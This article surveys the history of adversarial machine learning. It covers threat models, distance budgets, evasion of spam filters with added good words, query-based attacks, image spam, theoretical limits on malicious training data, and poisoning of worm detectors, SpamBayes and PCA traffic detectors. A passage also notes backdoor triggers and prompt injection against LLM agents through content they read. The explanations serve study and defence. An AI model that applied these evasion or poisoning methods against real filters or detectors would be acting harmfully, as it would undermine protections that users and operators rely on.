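# Adversarial Examples and the History of Attacks on Machine Learning

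## What it means to attack a learned model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack programs that learn from data and how to defend them. Researchers call such a program a model, and it might sort email, recognise road signs or hold a conversation. A training procedure derives the model's rules from examples, so nobody writes them out. An attacker can therefore try to make the model fail by tampering with either the input it receives in use or the examples it learns from. Researchers were tricking spam filters with altered emails by 2004, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, and the language models of 2026 are still vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

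Ordinary machine learning assumes that the training examples and the inputs that arrive later are independent draws from a single source (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). Developers usually test a model by holding back part of their data, training on the rest and counting the mistakes on the part they held back. That count predicts future performance only if future inputs look like the old ones. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) treats the i.i.d. assumption as fair for machine translation but false for intrusion detection, where adversaries will look for inputs that the model gets wrong.

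*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two ways an attacker can break the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The attacker can choose unusual inputs, so that they are no longer identically distributed, or find one input the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, so that they are no longer independent. A model that errs on one input in a hundred scores 99% in testing, but 0% against an attacker who finds one of those errors and sends only that input.

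More of the usual testing does not help much. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same data into training and test parts, uses only data that developers collected while designing the model. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) rejects it as a test of security for that reason. Random trials also tend to miss rare faults. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately, so its rarity offers little protection.

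### A toy spam filter

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a simple and useful kind. The classifier turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. For an email, each feature could be 1 if a particular word appears and 0 if it does not. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold.

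Here is a spam filter of that kind with only five words in its vocabulary.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| free | +2.0 |
| prize | +1.5 |
| meeting | −1.2 |
| report | −0.9 |
| thanks | −0.8 |

The filter treats a message as spam if its score exceeds 1. Each word counts once, however often it appears, and words outside the table score 0. The message "Claim your free prize" scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

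Working filters have used the same form with many more features. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built two such filters from 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and kept just under 290,000 features. In one, a naive Bayes filter, each weight is the logarithm of how many times as likely the word is to appear in spam as in legitimate mail. If the toy filter's weights came from that rule, +2.0 would mean that "free" is about 7.4 times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a legitimate one, and −1.2 would mean that "meeting" is about 3.3 times as likely to appear in a legitimate message as in spam. The threshold is chosen separately, and lowering it blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail.

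Lowd and Meek's other filter was a logistic regression, and it learns its weights by repeated correction, much as neural networks do. Correction needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. Logistic regression first converts the score *s* into a probability that the message is spam. With the toy filter's threshold of 1, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 1))

which gives 0.92 for the message above. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the message really is spam, the loss is 0.08. If it is legitimate, the model was confidently wrong and the loss is 2.58.

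Training searches for weights that make the average loss small. The gradient is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, so the training procedure takes a small step the opposite way and repeats. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare this to getting to the bottom of a river canyon by looking all around for the steepest slope down and going that way.

Suppose the toy filter trained on one more message, "Claim your free prize", which a user who really had entered a raffle marked as legitimate. For logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of each word present is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, here 0.92 − 0 = 0.92. With a step size of 0.1 and the threshold held fixed, the weight of "free" would fall from 2.0 to 1.91 and that of "prize" from 1.5 to 1.41. The other three weights would not change, because their words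 do not appear in the message. This single label would make the filter slightly more lenient towards every later message containing either word.

The same calculus also works on inputs. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input gives the small change that raises the error fastest. In the toy filter, a word's effect on the score is simply its weight, so no calculation is needed. But Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of stacked logistic regressions, and no single number in the stack gives the effect of one pixel on the final answer. The gradient gives that effect for all the pixels at once. Biggio and Roli recall that when they asked how anyone could attack a classifier too complicated to inspect, the gradient was the answer.

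### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues note that security claims made without one tend to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could defeat a defense by flipping bits in the model's stored weights.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' goals by the property they damage. An attack on integrity produces wrong answers that suit the attacker, as when one scam gets past a spam filter that still works for everyone else. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its proper users, perhaps by corrupting its training until it blocks most real mail, or by flooding it with inputs that take unusually long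 to process. An attack on privacy extracts information about the people whose data went into training or about the model itself. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its developers tried to prevent.

Attackers' goals also differ in how specific they are. Goodfellow remarks that to fool a face-recognition lock, an intruder must be mistaken for a person who has access, not just for someone else. Confusingly, researchers use the word "targeted" in two senses. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use it for an attack that aims at one chosen wrong answer. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack aimed at particular inputs or users, whatever the wrong answer is.

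An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. For cases in between, Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may or may not have: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who lacks the weights can often train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that an attack built on one model also works against a different one.

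Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks a model with no knowledge of it. Someone who sends pictures to an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and that it learned from photographs of animals. Goodfellow similarly complains that authors use "black box" for very different levels of access, and says they should state which they mean. For instance, each query reveals more if the attacker sees the model's confidence in the chosen class as well as the class itself.

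Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A small secret, like an encryption key, is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. They give the example of a defender who adds one fixed list of random numbers to every output of a network. This fails because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract it from the output they received and recover the list.

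Capability describes which parts of the system the attacker can touch. Evasion changes the input to a trained model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning changes or adds training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A third kind of attacker changes nothing and only sends queries, which is enough for many privacy attacks. Some attacks need two capabilities, such as backdoors, where poisoned data plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also count control of the labels, source code and model weights as separate capabilities. These distinctions matter in practice because many people can post a web page that ends up in a training set, but few can choose its label.

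The three parts do not always combine in obvious ways. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes a privacy attacker who may know and rewrite the whole training set except for one record, and who aims to learn that record. This attacker is unrealistically powerful by most standards, but a defence that holds against it also protects the record from any weaker attacker.

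Researchers still describe attacks in these terms in 2026, including attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) keeps goal and knowledge and adds the attacker's position (an outsider, a user, or a supplier of components) and persistence (one attempt or a long campaign). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes white-box access to models whose weights anyone can download and black-box access to models that companies host. The attacker's capability is write access to something the agent will later read, such as an email or a web page, and the attacker never speaks to the agent directly.

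Another assumption, often unstated, is who moves first, and it affects whether the attacker or the defender has the easier job. If the attacker moves first, Goodfellow observes, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. In real systems the defender mostly moves first, because a company releases a product and attackers then have as long as they like to study it.

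### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who may change an input in any way can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. Studies of evasion therefore usually set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance.

Work on images mostly uses two distance measures. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. As an example, we can compare an image of three grey pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, with two altered copies of it.

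| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | L2 from original | L∞ from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Copy B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The changes in copy A are 0.1, 0 and −0.2, so its L2 distance from the original is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22. Which copy is closer to the original depends on the measure. An L2 budget of 0.24 allows copy A but not copy B, while an L∞ budget of 0.18 allows copy B but not copy A.

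The gap between L∞ and L2 distance is much larger in a full-sized image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 0.01, which few people would notice, gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 3.9. Changing only fifteen of them from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 distance, but an L∞ distance of 1. A claim that a model resists attacks "of size ε" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies how distance is measured.

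With a budget in place, researchers can define robustness exactly. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss as

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], taking the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here x is an ordinary input, y its correct class, f the model and L the loss. The formula takes the largest loss that a permitted change can cause for each input, then averages over inputs (the E). Robust accuracy applies the same idea to correct answers instead of loss. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget.

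Researchers usually cannot compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they run the best attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. This measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, and a better attack can only lower it. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating the measurement at increasing budgets and plotting the results. Of two classifiers, the one that is more accurate on clean data may lose its accuracy sooner as the attack grows stronger.

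Goodfellow argues for keeping ε small so that an altered image can inherit the label of the original. Scoring an attack requires the right answer for each altered image, and paying people to label millions of them is slow and expensive. On this view ε should be as large as possible without changing the right answer. Invisibility, the reason often given for keeping ε small, is not required. He calls this arrangement a toy game, useful for basic research but a poor model of real attackers, who have no reason to keep their changes within ε. Carlini and colleagues largely agree but think the exercise worthwhile, because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though withstanding the small changes does not show that a model would withstand realistic attacks.

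Pixel distances make no sense for some inputs. An attacker can make large changes to a malicious program, as long as it still runs and does its harm. In the toy spam filter, every feature is 0 or 1, so the natural budget is the number of words a spammer may add or remove while the message still conveys its offer.

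## Spam filters and the first attacks on inputs, 2004–2010

Spam filters that learned from examples worked well at first. Then, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), spammers began to add innocent words to their messages and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. Paul Graham observes in his essay *So Far, So Good* that spammers can get past a statistical filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones.

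A spammer can get a message past the toy filter by adding words. "Claim your free prize" scores 3.5, and the filter blocks anything above 1. Adding "meeting" and "report" lowers the score to 1.4, which is still above the limit. Adding "thanks" as well lowers it to 0.6, and the message passes. The recipient sees the same offer with three unrelated words at the end.

A real spammer cannot see the weights and has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words are a poor guess. Graham points out that they are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail, and that most have never occurred in either.

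John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tested whether adding random words to spam could get it past a filter, and presented the results at a conference at MIT in January 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through, as Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* He then tried an attack with feedback. He sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words, and each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that reports back when someone opens the message. He used the reports to train a second filter, which identified a small set of words that could get spam past his own filter.

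The words, which included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were specific to Graham-Cumming. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a Python mailing list, guessed that he had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. Another contributor suggested taking words from the victim's public web pages instead of using the 10,000 emails. Graham-Cumming (2004) had tried that too. His filter classified about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online as purely legitimate, but this method worked less well than the one with feedback.

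Blocking remote images stops the web bug, and sending 10,000 messages to reach one person is a lot of work. But Wittel and Wu noted in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that the effort might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. They also tested two filters by adding words to a short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate, while CRM114 accepted none, even with 400 words. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most statistical filters rely on heavily.

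### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to work out what an ideal spammer would do and how a filter should respond. They treated classification as a game between two players. The filter gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and it loses far more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting a spam message through. It may also take a loss for measuring some features. The spammer gains from each spam message that gets through but takes a loss for each change, since changes can make the message sell less.

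Dalvi and colleagues have the filter and the spammer take turns. The filter first learns from untampered mail, the spammer finds the best response, and the filter then adjusts to that response. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows the original filter completely. Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, but finding one here is generally intractable because there are far too many possible filters and disguises.

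The spammer must find the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score to the threshold or below. In the toy filter, the score must fall by at least 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Suppose that adding a word costs 1 and that disguising a word, for example as "fr3e", costs 3 because it puts off buyers. Adding all three good words costs 3. Disguising "free" and adding "meeting" also works but costs 4, so the spammer adds the three words. If a delivered message were worth only 2, evading the filter would not be worth the cost.

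With many features, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. To get a nearly optimal answer in reasonable time, Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores and built the solution one feature at a time.

The adjusted filter changes one quantity in naive Bayes, the probability that a spam message looks like the one received. For a received message x′, this becomes

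P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summing over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. In the toy example, the padded message now takes on the probability of "Claim your free prize", because a spammer would turn one into the other. The bare message gets a spam probability of zero, because a spammer who could disguise it would have done so. This helps the filter stop blocking legitimate mail that looks like spam, but it also lets through a spammer who sends the bare message.

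In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was the lowest of the three used.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
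| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words swapped for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the adjusted filter performed as well against this attack as the ordinary filter had without it. The adjusted filter was less effective against synonyms. Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages in any of these tests.

When spammers and the filter kept taking turns, the game never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Spammers used the words that worked best against the filter until it learned to associate them with spam. They then dropped those words, which eventually became effective again.

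These results depend on the assumption that the spammer knows everything about the original filter but nothing about the adjustment. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic and doubted that the method would work against attackers who know less but keep trying.

### Finding good words with queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could learn just by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes one feature at a time to turn the first into the second. When the filter's decision flips, the attacker has a message near its decision boundary.

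If features can take any value, the attacker changes each one in turn until the decision flips again. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change, so the sizes of the changes reveal the relative weights. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Words are harder, because each is either present or absent and the attacker cannot change it gradually. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. But the attacker does not need to know every weight. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with an accepted message and makes it more like the spam the attacker wants to send. It undoes single differences, or replaces two with one, and keeps each change if the filter still accepts the message. They proved that the final message differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

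They tested it on the Hotmail filters described earlier, letting the attacker use 23,000 dictionary words. The median disguise changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression, and even the worst changed only 50% more than the minimum. The median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. The attacker never found a first word that flipped the decision in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression.

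A spammer with millions of messages to send would rather have one list of words that works on all of them, and Lowd and Meek's good word attacks produce such a list. In the toy filter, "Claim your" passes with a score of 0 and "Claim your free" fails with 2.0. Adding "meeting" to the second message lowers its score to 0.8, so it passes, and the attacker learns that "meeting" is a good word. Adding "report" instead lowers the score only to 1.1, so the message still fails and the attacker overlooks "report". By testing words on a blocked message closer to the threshold, the attacker could find weaker good words too.

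Lowd and Meek compared three ways of building the list. The first uses no queries and picks words that are common in public collections of English text but rare in public archives of spam. The second uses queries to find good words and keeps the first ones it finds. The third also ranks good words by testing them against spammy ones and keeps the strongest. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in parentheses.

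| Word list | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, best collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words actually made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

### Retraining and spreading the weight

Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes in ordinary use, missing 31% less spam, but nine words were enough to defeat it because single features could carry so much weight. Lowd and Meek rescaled both filters so that a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. The most negative single weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression, so one well-chosen feature could supply almost two-thirds of the weight needed to get past logistic regression.

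An obvious defence is to spread the weight more evenly, so that no single word has much influence. One way to do this is to add a penalty during training for the sum of the squared weights. A single weight of −1.2 adds 1.44 to that sum, while two weights of −0.6 add 0.72. If two words usually appear together, splitting the weight between them therefore reduces the penalty.

Lowd and Meek tried a stronger penalty of this kind on logistic regression. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped more, but it would have made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. Doubling the number of words needed is also a modest gain, because spammers can easily add words.

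Retraining worked much better. Lowd and Meek added good words to the spam in half of their test messages, retrained the filters on that half with the correct labels, and tested the filters on the other half. Before retraining, an attack using the first good words found had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for logistic regression. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they originally had without one. But the attacker in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek could only assume and hope that a real filter would retrain faster than spammers could find new good words.

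They also considered giving inconsistent answers to confuse an attacker who sends queries. If the errors are random, the attacker can average them out by sending more queries, while ordinary users have to put up with the mistakes.

### Image spam

Spammers could also avoid the word filter by putting their text in a picture. Image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006, according to *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* by Wang, Josephson and colleagues. Filter developers responded with text-recognition software and with hashes, short fingerprints of a file that identify exact copies. Spammers then bent, rotated and recoloured the text to defeat text recognition, much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They also shifted the picture, added dots or changed the font so that each copy would have a different hash.

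Copies of the same advertisement still look alike, and Wang and colleagues used this to detect spam images. Their system took images that other methods had already caught and searched for near-duplicates, comparing colours, coarse patterns of light and dark, and the directions of edges. It set the permitted distance from each known spam image using the nearest of 100,000 ordinary photographs, to avoid matching legitimate pictures. By combining the votes of the three comparisons, it caught 88.9% of the spam images and wrongly flagged about 7 in every million ordinary ones. But it caught only 64% of the images in one large group where position, line colours, font colours and fonts all varied at once.

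Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much an attacker gained by defeating text recognition. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, adds up scores from many rules, only one of which used text recognition. The researchers replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam emails with their own and distorted the text in three ways, keeping it readable to people. At full strength, two of the distortions reduced the rule's detection rate to zero. The full filter still caught 75% to 90% of the emails through its other rules, which examined things like the headers and the sender's reputation.

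This experiment changed only the images, so it shows how much worse a filter performs when one rule fails. A spammer who also altered the headers could evade the filter more often. Biggio and colleagues recommended looking for the distortion itself, since honest senders have little reason to make their text hard for software to read.

### A taxonomy and a warning

By 2006 researchers were asking whether the same problems would affect other systems that learn. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their main example an intrusion detector, which watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They classified attacks along three axes:

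- **Influence.** Poisoning is a causative attack. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the model or looks for inputs it gets wrong.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set, such as one chosen intrusion. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any intrusion that gets through.
- **Security violation.** An attack damages either integrity or availability, in the senses given earlier. An availability attack may lead administrators to switch the detector off.

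The word attacks on spam filters were all exploratory attacks on integrity. Barreno and colleagues warned that hiding the model might not prevent such attacks, because an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, and replies such as "Request denied" reveal information. Sharing one model among many users lets it learn about new threats sooner, but an attacker with a copy can test intrusions against it in private.

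They suggested several defences, including the penalty on large weights, random changes to the decision boundary and deliberately misleading replies. They described these ideas as speculative and noted drawbacks, such as that a penalty makes a model adapt less well to legitimate data and that randomness adds errors even when nobody is attacking.

Their other warning was about systems that keep learning while in use, since an attacker can shift them gradually and the change may be hard to notice. They analysed a simple detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance, or radius, of the average of its past data, and then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker repeatedly places points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the intrusion they want to get through, and each retraining moves the region that way. If the detector starts with N honest points, moving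 the region by D radii takes at least

N (e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 attack points to move it one radius and 19,000 to move it three. The calculation assumes that all the new data comes from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues suggested extending it to the more realistic case where honest data keeps arriving during the attack.

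## The first attacks on training data, 1985–2012

Theorists studied corrupted training data long before the experiments on spam filters. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning from examples, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and a year later he extended it to examples that contain errors. Kearns and Li took up the same problem in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993. They had careless teachers and faulty equipment in mind more than attackers, but because nobody can predict what a hardware fault will do to data, they assumed the worst and let an adversary choose the errors.

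### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

In the PAC model, a learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule. For any distribution of examples, it must find, with high probability, a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction ε of future examples. (Here ε is the target error rate, not a perturbation budget.) In Valiant's extension, each example has a fixed chance of being malicious, and an adversary chooses what the malicious ones contain. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and everything the learner has worked out so far.

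Kearns and Li proved that a learner cannot in general reach error ε if the malicious share of its examples is

ε / (1 + ε)

or more. For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. It applies to every learning algorithm, however long it runs and however many examples it receives.

The proof makes two different rules produce identical data. Suppose a learner knows that pill adverts are spam, and that either raffle notices or newsletters, but not both, are also spam. The learner asks for examples of spam. Genuine spam is 90% pill adverts and 10% whichever of the other two is spam. Here is what 110 examples could contain if 10 are malicious.

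| Correct rule | Pill adverts | Raffle notices | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle notices are spam | 90 genuine | 10 genuine | 10 malicious |
| Newsletters are spam | 90 genuine | 10 malicious | 10 genuine |

The learner sees the same 110 messages either way. The adversary uses the same method on the examples of legitimate mail, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of genuine spam. More examples would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Ten malicious messages in 110 is 9.1%, and an adversary who controls a larger share can supply correct examples some of the time with the same effect.

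*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples when the malicious share is Δ below the limit. Halving that gap therefore quadruples the minimum number of examples.

Random mistakes do much less harm. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird, who studied genuine examples with randomly flipped labels. With such random errors, efficient algorithms can learn some kinds of rule even when nearly half the labels are wrong. An adversary does more harm because it can make all its errors support the same wrong rule and can invent examples that would never occur naturally.

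Valiant had suggested that learning might be feasible "only with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li saw their results as partly confirming this. But they also showed that a learner that picks the rule that disagrees least often with a large enough sample will reach error ε as long as the share of malicious examples is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take impractically long.

In this model, the adversary may corrupt only randomly selected examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this with an adversary who also chooses which examples to corrupt. They found that the results differ greatly depending on whether an efficient learner must handle every possible distribution of examples or only a fixed one.

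### Misleading a worm detector with real worms

The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof relies on false labels, but Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can do serious damage even when every label is correct.

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. Defenders can block a worm with a signature, a set of byte strings that identifies its traffic. A system called Polygraph learned signatures automatically from captured copies of a worm. One of its algorithms found the strings that appeared in every copy and blocked any traffic containing all of them. A worm can scramble most of its contents, but a few strings have to stay the same for it to break into a machine, and the algorithm was supposed to find those strings.

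In the first attack, the worm's author adds hundreds of useless strings to every copy, and Polygraph includes them in the signature. New copies then leave out one useless string, so they no longer match the signature. When Polygraph captures one of these copies and corrects the signature, the author drops another string. With 400 useless strings, the signature misses every new copy until Polygraph has captured 400 of them.

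The author has to know when each new signature comes out, so Newsome and colleagues also tried a simpler version. Each copy includes each of α useless strings with probability p. After Polygraph has captured s copies, the expected share of new copies that it misses is

1 − p^(α·p^s)

The inner term, α·p^s, is the expected number of useless strings that happen to appear in every captured copy and so end up in the signature. With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, that is about 242. A new copy contains all 242 only 30% of the time, so Polygraph misses 70% of new copies.

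Newsome and colleagues then simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, with Polygraph watching 1,000 addresses. A worm that only scrambled its contents infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%, before Polygraph stopped it. A worm that dropped useless strings one at a time infected 330,000, and one that included them at random infected 305,000. These figures probably understate the damage, because the simulation assumed every new signature reached all machines instantly.

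Polygraph also had a naive Bayes algorithm, which resisted both of these attacks but not a third. In the third attack, the worm carries some strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. Polygraph must then either block that traffic or miss the worm, and capturing more copies of the worm does not help. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that spammers could do something similar by using the vocabulary of job offers. A filter that learned from such spam might block a real offer.

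Their preferred remedy was to watch what happens inside a vulnerable program as the worm breaks in. This shows which parts of the worm's message matter, so the defender can ignore the rest.

### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a real spam filter that Wittel and Wu had already evaded by adding common words to spam. The new attack assumes that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. The filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Users then have to turn it off or search through their spam folders, and either way they see more spam.

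SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, the score is

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the word "quorum" appears in 5 of 1,000 legitimate messages and in none of 1,000 spam messages, so its score is 0. The attacker sends 20 messages containing it. The word is now in 20 of 1,020 spam messages, or 1.96%, and still in 0.5% of legitimate ones. Its score rises to 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.005), or about 0.80.

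The same 20 messages would have little effect on a common word. If a word appears in 500 of the legitimate messages and 100 of the spam messages, its score rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. Nelson notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), that rare words are the easiest to poison but the least likely to appear in future mail. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including as many words as possible.

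Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a spam filter with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack messages containing an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

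The attack involved more text than the figure of 1% suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Still, an ideal learner, with unlimited time and examples, could have done much better. Kearns and Li's ε/4 result implies that it could keep its error to about 4% with 1% malicious data, provided some available rule classified all the honest mail correctly.

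An attacker who wants to block one message can send much shorter emails. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The company sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. In tests on 20 target messages, 300 attack emails changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words.

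It is unclear whether spammers ever did this. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that a very similar attack had appeared in a technical report four years earlier and that he had not seen spammers use it. But Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that look like poisoning attempts. None advertises anything, and three are full of rare words.

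### Hiding a flood of network traffic

Poisoning can also help a later attack succeed. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe normal traffic quite well. The detector removes these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if too much is left over, as usually happens during a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic.

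An attacker who controls one entry point to the network can add junk traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood while the detector is training. The attacker adds more chaff when traffic is heavy, which makes the volume on that route vary widely. PCA treats this variation as a normal pattern, so when the flood comes, the detector subtracts much of it along with the normal traffic.

The researchers tested this with recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, and simulated floods along all 144 routes. According to Nelson's later, fuller account, the detector missed 3.67% of floods without poisoning and 28% after a week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The detector missed 38% if the attacker could see traffic across the whole network.

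An attacker can do better by adding chaff gradually. In what Rubinstein and colleagues called the Boiling Frog attack, the amount of chaff started small and grew by 5% a week. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Barreno and colleagues had calculated a similar gradual shift for their simple detector.

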